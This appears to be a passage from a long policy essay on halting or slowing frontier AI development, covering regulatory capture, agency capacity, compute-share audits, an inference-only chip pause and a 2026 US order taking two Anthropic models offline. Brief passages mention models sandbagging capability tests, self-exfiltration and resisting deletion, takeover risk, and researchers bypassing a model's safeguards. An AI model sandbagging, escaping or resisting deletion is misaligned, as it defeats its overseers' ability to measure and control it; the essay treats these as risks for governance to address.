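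One reader of Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, suspects that this is the purpose. He accuses the leading labs of wanting rules in place before their customers realise that openly available models are cheaper and good enough.

But politics does not always favour the biggest companies. When the US government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler argued that small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. American AI bills that apply only above a compute threshold similarly exempt small developers.

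Under a flat halt there is no paperwork to burden newcomers, but the level of the limit still decides who gains. If the government sets it at the level of the best existing models, the leaders can't pull ahead and everyone else can legally catch up. If it sets the limit much lower, the leaders own models that nobody else may reproduce. Under MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, a newcomer could not match a model trained with $10^{26}$ until better methods had cut the compute required by a factor of 100. At the rate Barnett cites, with the requirement halving every nine months, that would take

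$$9\times\log_2 100\approx 60\ \text{months}.$$

The rate comes from computer vision, so five years is only a rough guide. MIRI would also restrict research into better methods, which would make the wait longer. A strict halt could therefore be worth a lot to the companies it seems to hurt most, unless free models were good enough to keep those companies' prices down. A government that chose a low limit might have to regulate what they charged.

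Two California bills show how hard it is to judge motives, since both have support from firms they cover. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over harm their models caused. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct.

Stigler's theory predicts that support. A company facing large lawsuits would like a certificate that protects it, and a register of auditors could become the kind of occupational licence that he thought professions use to keep out competitors. But a firm may also support a law because it already complies, wants one predictable rule, or has managers who think the law is right. A register with rules of conduct could even make auditors harder to capture. A firm's support for a bill is therefore a reason to look more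 closely, but it doesn't prove capture. A sceptic could compare successive drafts with what the companies asked for, and check whether the changes left the public worse protected.

### Officials who use the rule for their own ends

Tabarrok expects politicians to neglect the risk of an AI catastrophe, as they neglect debt and climate change, because most of the harm would fall outside any one country's borders and after its next election. They have much stronger reasons to seek better weapons than their rivals and to protect organised groups at home, such as copyright holders. He therefore expects regulation to slow civilian AI while military and police work on AI continues, which would give a relative boost to what he calls "the most dystopian uses".

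He cites nuclear technology as a precedent. Governments restricted civilian nuclear power so tightly that the industry stagnated, while they raced each other to build the most dangerous weapons in history. He also doubts that politicians would understand the warning. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

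One commenter asked why anyone would trust companies instead, since they care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that owners do think ahead, because the future affects what they can sell for today. A retiring farmer who exhausts the soil, for example, will get less for the farm. This argument works badly for AI, because investors can't easily test whether a model will escape control, the way a farm's buyer can test the soil, and most of the people it might kill own no shares in the company. Tabarrok concedes that private incentives are far from perfect, but argues that nobody has shown that governments would improve them.

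Kokotajlo replied that regulation often misfires but that doing nothing is worse. He compared it to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo distrusts this reasoning. He thinks strict regulation could itself cause a catastrophe, either because it leads to totalitarianism or because governments turn out to be worse than companies at making AI safe. But Wei Dai, who says he has arguably lived under totalitarianism, expects advanced AI to make it more likely, and supports a pause partly to gain time to prevent that.

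The nuclear comparison needs adjusting before it applies to a halt. The US government built atomic bombs in its own laboratories before a civilian nuclear industry existed. Today it buys its most capable AI models from companies. A halt on those companies would eventually hold back the military too, unless the government started its own project with the chips and researchers that the halt had left idle.

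A halt that exempted the military would therefore be more dangerous in this respect than a licensing system, because it would leave only the state at the frontier. Licensing would probably leave several companies there, and they could refuse to do certain work. Advocates of a halt need a law that also binds the government, and they probably need foreign inspectors to check that the government complies.

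The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a company can refuse the government and how officials may respond. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, could have cancelled the contract, but instead he announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, using a power intended for foreign adversaries that Washington had never used against an American company. He said he wanted to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic.

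Ball, who had worked in the same administration, thought this probably exceeded the department's legal authority. He believed the department could at most forbid contractors to use Anthropic's models in military work. TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026) reports that he would rather see the government supervise AI companies as it supervises banks, and claim priority access to compute in an emergency, than threaten to destroy the companies. In March, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against the designation.

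The episode is good evidence that officials will stretch a legal power to punish a company that defies them. They did it without a halt law, and the June suspension of Claude Fable 5 also relied on a law written for another purpose. So refusing to pass a halt law would not remove the danger, and a narrowly written AI law might even reduce it by leaving officials less room to improvise.

Licensing would have made Hegseth's task easier. An official who wants to hurt a company can delay its application, and a judge may find it hard to determine why. Under a flat halt officials would issue no permits, but they would still decide which data centres to inspect first and which chips to order off. A hostile official could do a lot of damage that way, though probably less than by withholding permits. The injunction shows that a court can act within weeks when officials announce their intentions openly,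 but a preliminary injunction generally lasts only until the court decides the case.

Ball's worst fear is a state run by a few people who control AI, with a protected class living off its legal privileges and a large, powerless class beneath them. He thinks licensing makes this substantially more likely. He told 80,000 Hours that his main worry about early regulation was that it would lock society into a bad arrangement that nobody wanted. A short halt seems less likely to do that than a permanent licensing agency, but only if it stays short.

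### Safeguards and their limits

Moss and Carpenter argue that American regulators already have better defences against capture than people assume, including courts, public comment on proposed rules and a free press. A halt would need additional defences.

| Safeguard | What it would do | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunset clause | End the halt on a fixed date unless Congress renews it | Companies know exactly when to lobby |
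| Courts | Let companies challenge orders, and make officials give reasons | Judges often defer on national security, and companies can sue to delay |
| Published criteria | Put the limit and every exemption in the text of the law | The limit goes out of date as methods improve, and whoever revises it has discretion again |
| Separate funding | Keep the agency's budget away from annual political bargaining | Congress can still change the arrangement |
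| Independent experts | Give officials advice that does not come from the companies | Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies or might like to |

The shortage of independent experts is a particular problem in regulating AI. Even without corruption, regulators may favour an industry because they have absorbed its views or because only the industry can explain how its products work. A flat halt reduces regulators' dependence on the industry while it lasts, since counting chips takes little expertise. The dependence returns when officials must decide whether it is safe to lift the halt.

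Funding the agency could also create a conflict of interest. A licensing agency can charge applicants, as drug regulators do, but it then depends on the companies for its income. A halt would have no applicants, so a government could instead charge owners for each registered chip. The inspectorate sketched earlier would cost $300 million a year and watch ten million chips, so the charge would be $30 per chip a year, or about a thousandth of what an H100 cost in 2025. But an agency funded this way would have some reason to want more chips in the world.

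Moss and Carpenter also mention a proposal that the White House office that reviews new regulations should examine cases where an agency has failed to act. Such reviews could expose corrosive capture, since a regulator that has given in to an industry may do nothing. They would not help against a president misusing the halt, because the office works for the president.

Some protections against abuse by officials, most clearly a sunset clause, also make it easier for companies to weaken a halt. If the halt has no expiry date, its opponents need 60 votes in the Senate to get a repeal past a filibuster. If it expires by itself, its supporters need 60 votes to renew it, so 41 senators can end it by blocking a vote. Congress could avoid this by putting the expiry date on the exemptions instead, so that a military project or a favoured company would lose its exemption unless lawmakers voted openly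 to extend it. Ball and Bostrom would object that the halt itself would then have no end date.

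## The case for building capacity first

Some people who would not halt frontier training today still want governments to be able to halt it later. In the meantime, they would have governments hire experts, pass reporting laws and develop ways to check what companies do with their chips.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) contains the fullest version of this argument. Winter and Bullock think AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody can predict which dangers it will bring. They argue that governments will eventually have to oversee a technology this important militarily, and that a competent agency takes years to build. They therefore want governments to start building one now, and to wait for better evidence before restricting anything. They would spend an almost unlimited amount of public money on this. They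 say a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would still be worth its cost, given what is at stake in the other 5%.

They think a ban on frontier development is bad policy, and in April 2026 they saw no realistic chance of one becoming law soon. But they say people who want a ban should support the same preparations in the meantime.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from August, Fist, Khan and colleagues don't know whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they think their preferred way of slowing it will be impossible unless the government prepares now. They also fear that an unprepared government would face a backlash and respond with crude measures, such as broad bans on data centres. In November, 40 of 41 ballot measures related to data centres went against the industry, according to Krueger (2026) in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*.

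### What the existing agencies can do

In the United States, the obvious place to start building capacity is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, but it is in poor shape. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year. At the $200,000 per employee assumed earlier for an inspectorate, that would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computers. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since.

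The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials say the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

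The table compares CAISSI with the nearest British and European bodies and with the Super Intelligence Force that Trump set up in the autumn.

| Body | Staff and money | Independence | Power to stop a company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISSI (US) | $10 million a year, no permanent head, recent departures | Part of the Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House | None. It tests models and advises |
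| AI Security Institute (UK) | About $80 million a year, roughly 100 technical staff in 2025 | Part of the science ministry | None. It tests models and advises |
| AI Office (EU) | About 125 staff in 2025, paid from the European Commission's budget | Part of the Commission | The Commission can order a model off the EU market |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Led by officials who hold other posts | Answers to the president | None of its own. Its members can use powers their agencies already have |

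(The British budget comes from the Associated Press figure that CAISSI gets about an eighth as much. Winter and Bullock put the gap at roughly ten times.)

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of the four. Under the EU's AI Act it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. But the Act covers models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission could not use it to stop a training run in Texas if the resulting model never went on sale in Europe.

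In the United States, different offices hold the power to stop a company and the ability to judge its models. CAISSI tests models but can't order a company to do anything, and the June suspension of two Anthropic models relied on export-control law. The Force may bring that power and ability closer together. But its leading figures include the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. A lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that this makes model safety a matter of national security, to be handled with discretion and secrecy.

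Testing has also become harder because companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks without a person prompting them. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate such agents, says there is no standard process for testing them, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. The usual method checks whether the agent booked the right flight, so it misses serious mistakes the agent made along the way.

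Money alone would not fix this quickly. Winter and Bullock say AI companies can pay experts tens or hundreds of times what a government can, and that American hiring procedures are slow. The EU also faces political pressure to share posts among its member nationalities. People who want to build capacity first have therefore looked for designs that need few experts.

### Collecting information before making rules

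Winter and Bullock begin with information, because companies can produce most of it and the government can require it with a fairly simple law.

The first requirement would be transparency. California and New York already have laws that make frontier developers publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks. The companies write these plans, and academics, campaigners and rival firms can check them for faults at no cost to the state. A federal law would then require confidential reports on matters that companies can't safely publish, such as the results of internal safety tests and the measures that protect a model from theft.

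The Biden administration proposed a rule of this kind, which the export-control bureau would have run. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send the bureau one email every few months. The companies asked for changes to the details but did not object to the idea. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

Once reports were arriving regularly, auditors would check whether each company's safety plan was good enough and whether the company was following it. The auditors could be officials or independent firms. Illinois now has an audit law, so this step has begun at the state level rather than the federal level. Winter and Bullock would leave confidential reporting to the federal government, because few states have the staff to secure or use the information.

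They would also protect whistleblowers, who can tell a government things that would otherwise take a team of investigators to discover. California's frontier AI law has special protections for employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if assessing or managing those risks is part of their job. A bill from the Republican senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone who reports a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company had broken no law. This matters because few laws apply to AI. For example, releasing a model that can find thousands of unknown software flaws would probably have been legal.

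This approach removes the work of granting permits, since companies can train whatever they like as long as they report it. It still requires an office that can store trade secrets safely and has enough experts to understand them. Winter and Bullock suggest that the United States create a "reserve corps" of specialists who keep their private jobs and advise the government in an emergency.

The weakest point of the case for building capacity first is that an official who knows about a danger may have no power to stop it. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had shown them how a government could abuse such powers. But a government that followed their advice exactly might receive a report that a company was training something very dangerous, and then have to ask Congress for a law. They themselves note that Congress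 passed only 27 laws in 2023.

An "if-then commitment", a rule that takes effect only when a stated condition is met, could close part of this gap. Congress could now pass a halt that would start if, say, testers found that a model could copy itself to outside computers and resist deletion. Somebody would still have to decide whether the condition had been met, and the company would dispute it.

Winter and Bullock also want an agency to decide which models count as "frontier", because a definition in a statute soon goes out of date. A 2024 California bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its leading system. This is a problem for fixed thresholds, but companies could lobby the agency over each revision. A government with few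 experts may be safer with a threshold written into law that Congress has to revise every year or two.

### Compute shares and outside auditors

AI Futures Project has designed rules that go beyond reporting and would slow development directly. Most of them would regulate how a company divides its compute between different kinds of work.

In the simplest version, a company must use all of its compute to run existing models for outside customers, and leave idle whatever it can't use that way. This amounts to a halt, intended as a stopgap until the government can manage something less drastic.

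In the next version, the company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers, which would keep most of its revenue coming in. It would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from anyone else. Otherwise, a friendly customer could do part of the company's development work and send back the results.

At least 25% would go to safety research. This requirement is hard to enforce because much research improves both safety and capabilities, and a regulator will understand it less well than the company does. AI Futures addresses this by requiring the company to publish the code and results, with a few exceptions that auditors approve. A company could still use this share to make its models more capable, but it would pay for the work and its competitors would get the benefit. The auditor mainly has to check that the company has published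 the work, which is much easier than judging what the work is for.

That leaves 5% for improving capabilities. AI Futures assumes the published research would help capabilities about as much as another 5% would, so the effective share is around 10%. It would start the safety requirement lower, perhaps at 5% of compute, and raise it once the publication rules seemed to work. The government would also measure how capable the companies' internal models were, and adjust the percentages if progress was still too fast.

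The auditors would work inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit outside evaluators. Associated Press' *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that these evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes something similar for an agreement between the United States and China. Inspectors from both countries would be able to read, but not change, each company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would use monitoring systems that the companies already run, so nobody would have to invent new hardware first.

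Putting auditors in companies takes fewer people than putting inspectors in data centres. If five companies each needed 20 auditors, that would be 100 people, compared with roughly 1,000 inspectors to watch 100 sites around the clock. The auditors would need much more skill than the inspectors, and might cost $1 million a year each if they had to be hired away from the companies they audit. The total would then be $100 million, the amount the House Republicans' bill would give CAISSI. AI Futures also expects AI systems to do some of the auditing. A company might show an AI auditor secrets that it would hide from a person, because the AI's memory can be wiped afterwards.

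The government would still need the legal power to set the percentages, and AI Futures thinks creating an agency that could compel audits might require an act of Congress. The government would also need people who could measure capabilities reliably. A company could train its model to do badly on the tests to avoid stricter limits, though AI Futures thinks auditors with full access would probably notice.

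The weakest point is the auditors' independence. The Associated Press reports that under the voluntary arrangements, companies can restrict what evaluators see and can dispense with their evaluations. A law could have the government choose the auditors and charge the companies for them, but independent experts would still be scarce. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei's second essay proposes government or licensed testers, modeled on bank supervisors, who could block an AI system's training as well as its release. Companies would have more reason to influence auditors with that much power.

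AI Futures considers a different rule ideal if a government could run it well. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work causes an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep that chance below a ceiling, for example 1% a month. The ceiling is very high. With three companies at the limit, the total risk after 17 months would be

$$1-0.99^{3\times17}\approx 40\%.$$

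AI Futures illustrates this ceiling with an example in which the assessors put the risk at 75% if the companies go at full speed. The numbers are only illustrative, because AI Futures is highly uncertain how fast AI will advance and how hard it will be to control. Unlike a fixed share of compute, a risk ceiling would reward a company for using a safer but less efficient method. It could also slow work most at the later, more dangerous stages, while a fixed share of compute adds most of its extra time early on.

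A risk ceiling depends on the assessors' opinions, so it is very hard to prove that one of them was biased or bribed. A compute share applies equally to every frontier company, and anyone who later checks the records can catch an auditor who overlooked a violation. AI Futures recognises this difference. It gives a government with limited capacity a strong reason to choose compute shares, even if they are cruder.

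Any of these rules could also do harm if only the United States adopts it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country and a follower that keeps racing. It tests a monthly risk ceiling and a rule, again from AI Futures, that companies may use only older models to automate their research. In the model, each rule makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the risk for the world as a whole. So an agency could enforce its rules perfectly on American companies and still increase the global risk.

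### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired" pause. The pause would halt frontier training for about ten years by changing which chips factories make.

Most AI chips can both train models and run them. The researchers want factories to produce "inference-only" chips, which run finished models fast but restrict certain operations needed for training, making them impractical for training new ones. The philosopher Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, told Nautilus that the chips could also be made to run only models that had passed safety standards.

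The plan has roughly these steps.

1. The United States and China agree to pause, on condition that each can check the other.
2. Both governments find and register existing training-capable chips, and monitor how their owners use them.
3. The factories stop making training-capable chips and switch to inference-only ones.
4. Owners retire the old chips as the new ones arrive.
5. Researchers who need training-capable chips for other science use them at a few internationally supervised sites, where all the work is declared and open.

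Some such chips already exist. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes the Taalas HC1, which has one model's weights permanently built in and runs that model about ten times as fast as an ordinary AI chip. Few companies want such a chip now because a better model soon makes it obsolete. Three of the researchers behind the paper argue in Mint that a pause would solve this problem because the best model would stay the best for years.

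If it worked, the plan would remove the hardest task in earlier proposals, which is telling a secret training run from ordinary inference. Nobody would need to inspect what an inference-only chip was doing. A thief or smuggler who obtained a million of them could not use them to train a frontier model. Governments would also not have to choose between trusting a data centre and switching it off, so people could keep using existing AI systems.

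Much of the remaining work would happen at a few factories, which the authors think governments can watch. A machine that prints the finest circuits fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German firm. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complicated to hide. William Fithian, a statistician and another author of the plan, says China has come closest to making everything itself but still needs foreign parts.

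The plan would still require a lot from governments. Someone has to decide which models the new chips may run, and that decision would be worth a fortune to the developers chosen. The paper acknowledges that those developers could become monopolists and that governments might have to regulate them. Mistakes would also be expensive because the chips are permanent. If users found a dangerous flaw in a model, its owner might have to replace the hardware.

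The weakest point is the transition. Until factories have made enough new chips, the world will depend on around 20 million old ones, nearly all of which can train models. During those years, officials would have to search for hidden chips and carry out inspections, just as they would under any other halt. Fithian says that researchers are still developing the tools to verify that a chip isn't training, and that these will take some time to become reliable.

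He and his co-authors are optimistic about finding existing chips. Businesses record expensive computers in their accounts and report them to tax authorities to reduce their tax bills, so most chips leave a long paper trail. Krueger, another co-author, says their analysis suggests that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips.

If that is right, about 20,000 of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would escape. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with more than 100,000 chips in four to six months. Someone who managed to gather all 20,000 missing chips in one place would need five times as long to do the same training, or about two years. But Koopmanschap and Barten guess that around a million chips, fifty times as many, would stay hidden after a serious search. That would be enough for ten runs of Astra's size at once.

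The difference may come partly from different assumptions about governments. The hardwired pause applies to a world where the US and Chinese governments both want to find the chips and can search tax records and warehouses. Smuggled chips would still be missing from the tax records. No government has tried a census yet, so the 99.9% figure is still a forecast by people who support the plan.

A successful census would also not stop AI systems from becoming more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that developers can get much better results from an existing model without further training by letting it reason for longer, taking the best of many attempts, or connecting several copies with software. Cheap inference-only chips would make all of these methods cheaper. A model running on these chips could even devise better training methods, which would help anyone with a hidden stock of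 old chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inference takes relatively few chips, so governments would have to monitor nearly every cluster to be confident that no model was doing forbidden research.

A state with limited capacity could probably carry out the factory part of this plan with help from a few allies. It could safely rely on the rest only if it had already counted its chips, and Winter and Bullock's reporting laws would make that kind of preparation possible.

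### Whether waiting forfeits the chance

The most pressing objection to building capacity first is that the chance to halt may pass before the capacity exists. AI Futures thinks it would be good to slow development aggressively by the time AI can fully automate programming, and its members' median forecasts for when AI can do so range from 2027 to 2030. If a good agency takes several years to build, a government that starts in 2027 could easily finish too late.

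*The Closing Window* (2026) lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo. It rates political influence by AI companies as reversible, and the release of AI systems that can survive without their owners as almost impossible to reverse.

Political support may also fade. Krueger wants an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium, and thinks a new Congress might pass one. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI to be the Democrats' top priority on their first day in control. If the government responded with a plan to hire testers, voters might lose interest before the testers were ready. AI Futures warns of a related danger, that people will not agree a milestone has been passed until companies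 have passed a worse one.

People who favour preparation can reply that a halt nobody can enforce might not be much of a chance. In the first example of the earlier risk model, a weak government stops 60% of dangerous development and lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 7%. Suppose that waiting two years to build capacity would let it stop 80% instead. The risk would then be

$$0.10\times0.2\times1.5+0.01=0.04.$$

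Let $q$ be the probability that the government loses the chance to halt while it waits, in which case the risk stays at 10%. Waiting is better if

$$0.04(1-q)+0.10q<0.07,$$

which means that $q$ must be below 50%. If the two years of waiting add one percentage point of risk themselves, $q$ must be below a third. People who expect fully automated programming in 2027 may well think $q$ is higher than that, and people who expect it in the 2030s probably do not.

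The calculation treats halting and preparing as alternatives, but a government could stop training first and hire its inspectors during the halt. AI Futures thinks the US government could make American companies pause with almost no preparation, so the argument that capacity must come first is rather weak for a short domestic halt. The strongest reasons to wait are then the losses the halt itself would cause and the fear that a clumsy halt would turn the public against the idea.

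The case for building capacity first is much stronger for an international halt. Without preparation, AI Futures says, each country might have to switch off the large majority of its AI chips to convince the other that it is complying. Better ways to check compliance would make an agreement cheaper and probably longer. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, halving the cost of monitoring makes it worthwhile for both countries to keep cooperating for about 32 months, but if the cost doubles, they never start. Thirty-two months is about half of the five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, in AI Futures' plan for the United States and China.

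Some preparations also preserve the option of a halt while a government decides. *The Closing Window* finds that tracking new chips as they leave the factory is considerably easier than finding chips already sold. Every month without tracking adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to find. So a government that takes the objection seriously should begin by registering new chips, even before it improves its testing. AI Futures would also try out a small safety requirement now, with each company devoting 5 to 20% of its compute to safety, so that officials and companies learn how the rules work before anything depends on them. Its members disagree about whether to slow development aggressively today, but all support such a trial.

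### Whether new agencies would settle into permitting

The other main objection is that an agency created to prepare for a halt might never order one. Its staff would spend years testing models and finding them acceptable. They would come to know the companies' engineers, and some would hope to work with them. To order a halt, the agency would then have to admit that its earlier approvals had led to a dangerous situation, when the companies and perhaps the president were most opposed to stopping.

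As first introduced, the FRONTIER Act would create an emergency power to shut down AI systems, but the bill's design might leave the United States with less protection than before. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi points out that only a new under secretary in the Commerce Department could enforce the law, and that CAISSI would have no part in it. The Secretary of Commerce would choose the under secretary. If the under secretary chose not to enforce the law, nobody else could, because the bill would also permanently prevent the states from acting.

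Nuclear power, which Winter and Bullock also cite as over-regulated, suggests that regulators do not always drift towards approval. They worry more that an agency with new powers would look for excuses to use them. Which way an agency drifts probably depends on who blames it for mistakes. The public blames a nuclear regulator for an accident but hardly notices when a reactor is not built. An American AI agency would also face pressure from the White House whenever a Chinese company seemed to be catching up.

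Winter and Bullock's main safeguard against abuse is supervision by Congress and the White House, but this is only a partial safeguard while the White House is the source of CAISSI's troubles. A better one in their essay is to leave states free to regulate until Congress passes a federal rule on the same subject. Illinois could then keep requiring audits if the federal agency lost interest. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so leaving regulation open to the states has had wide support.

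Congress could also write the law so that training stops when the agency does nothing. AI Futures' compute shares would suit this approach. A company could use part of its compute to build more capable models only while independent auditors had recently and publicly confirmed that it was keeping to the limits. If the agency stopped publishing, as CAISSI has, the permission would lapse and the company would have to use all its compute to serve customers. An official who wanted to favour the industry would then have to sign a false statement, which is riskier than failing to act. But an understaffed agency would halt companies by accident, so Congress would have to pay for enough auditors to keep such halts from happening every few months.

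## What happened when governments tried to stop AI models and chips

No government is known to have ordered a company to stop training a frontier model. But in 2026 the US government forced two of the most capable models offline and continued to revise its four-year-old effort to keep advanced chips out of China. That year, Texas also paused approvals for connecting data centres to its electricity grid, and OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own training. These cases give some evidence about whether companies would obey an order to stop and how long a government could keep one in force.

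### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected organisations to use in defending computer systems.

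Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

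Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy was involved. Both accounts could be true if the call prompted the evaluation, but then officials had about a day to carry it out. The National Security Agency had reportedly already been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, partly because Anthropic had given more organisations access to the earlier Mythos model.

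On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes. David Sacks says Amodei refused, and White House officials described the order that followed as a last resort (Fortune, 2026). The formal letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

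Persuasion alone would have failed that afternoon. Anthropic turned down an informal demand, then obeyed a legal order in under five hours. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned of civil and criminal penalties in the letter.

### An export law used as an off switch

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

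Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. On these grounds, he required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere access to either model. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

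Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the order took effect at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Inspectors in a data centre who can't tell training from inference would face the same difficulty in separating banned use from permitted use.

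The legal basis was weak. Between 2009 and 2014 the bureau had issued three advisory opinions, and companies relied on them for the view that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone using Fable sees only its answers, not its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) does find the legal framework plausible on its face, but says that a ban on all foreign access would depend on showing that Fable's safeguards were inadequate.

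An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the courts had little time to review it.

### How the order ended

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick let the company restore Mythos 5 to approved American organisations and to its own foreign staff. He lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users got Fable back the next day.

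Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick said in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards".

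It is unclear how dangerous the flaw was. Anthropic says every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company has an interest in saying so, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who received Amazon's report from Anthropic, also thought the government's response didn't fit what the report contained.

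Kessler told Congress that assessing the risk was a job for CAISSI, the federal testing centre, which was then called CAISI. Yet Anthropic says that researchers from the centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, it is unclear which technical assessment supported the order.

### From using a model to training one

The Fable order is good evidence that a large American AI company will quickly obey a formal command, but much weaker evidence that a government could stop training.

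Anyone with an account could check that Fable was off, but training is much harder to observe from outside. The government also named two finished products, so nobody had to search for them. Officials enforcing a halt would have to discover models that had no public name yet.

Export law is also the wrong tool for a halt because it controls transfers, and a company that trains a model in Texas with American engineers transfers nothing to a foreigner. Frontier companies employ many foreign staff, so the government could make training harder by barring them from the model. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A company could still keep training with its remaining staff, so a halt would almost certainly need a new law.

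The order did not stop Anthropic from using its chips for other work. Customers who would have used Fable moved to older models or rival companies, and Anthropic could use any chips this freed for training. An order that stops people from using a model could therefore speed up work on the next one, at least slightly.

Anthropic also had good reasons to comply and negotiate. Investors had valued it at $965 billion, it had just filed confidentially to go public, and it called the order a misunderstanding that it hoped to clear up soon. It would have far more reason to fight a halt lasting years.

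The order does support the idea that a government can do a lot with few staff, because a letter to one company changed how another released its products, without any inspectors. On 26 June OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whom the administration had approved, and said the government had asked it to. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

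People who worry about misuse can cite the same fact. A person familiar with the order told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", and the government had published no standard for companies to meet. Officials said they had no plans for similar controls on rival models. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk only months before, so many observers suspected a grudge, though Sacks denied any connection. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government used such a blunt tool because it had no standard way to evaluate models and no milder remedies.

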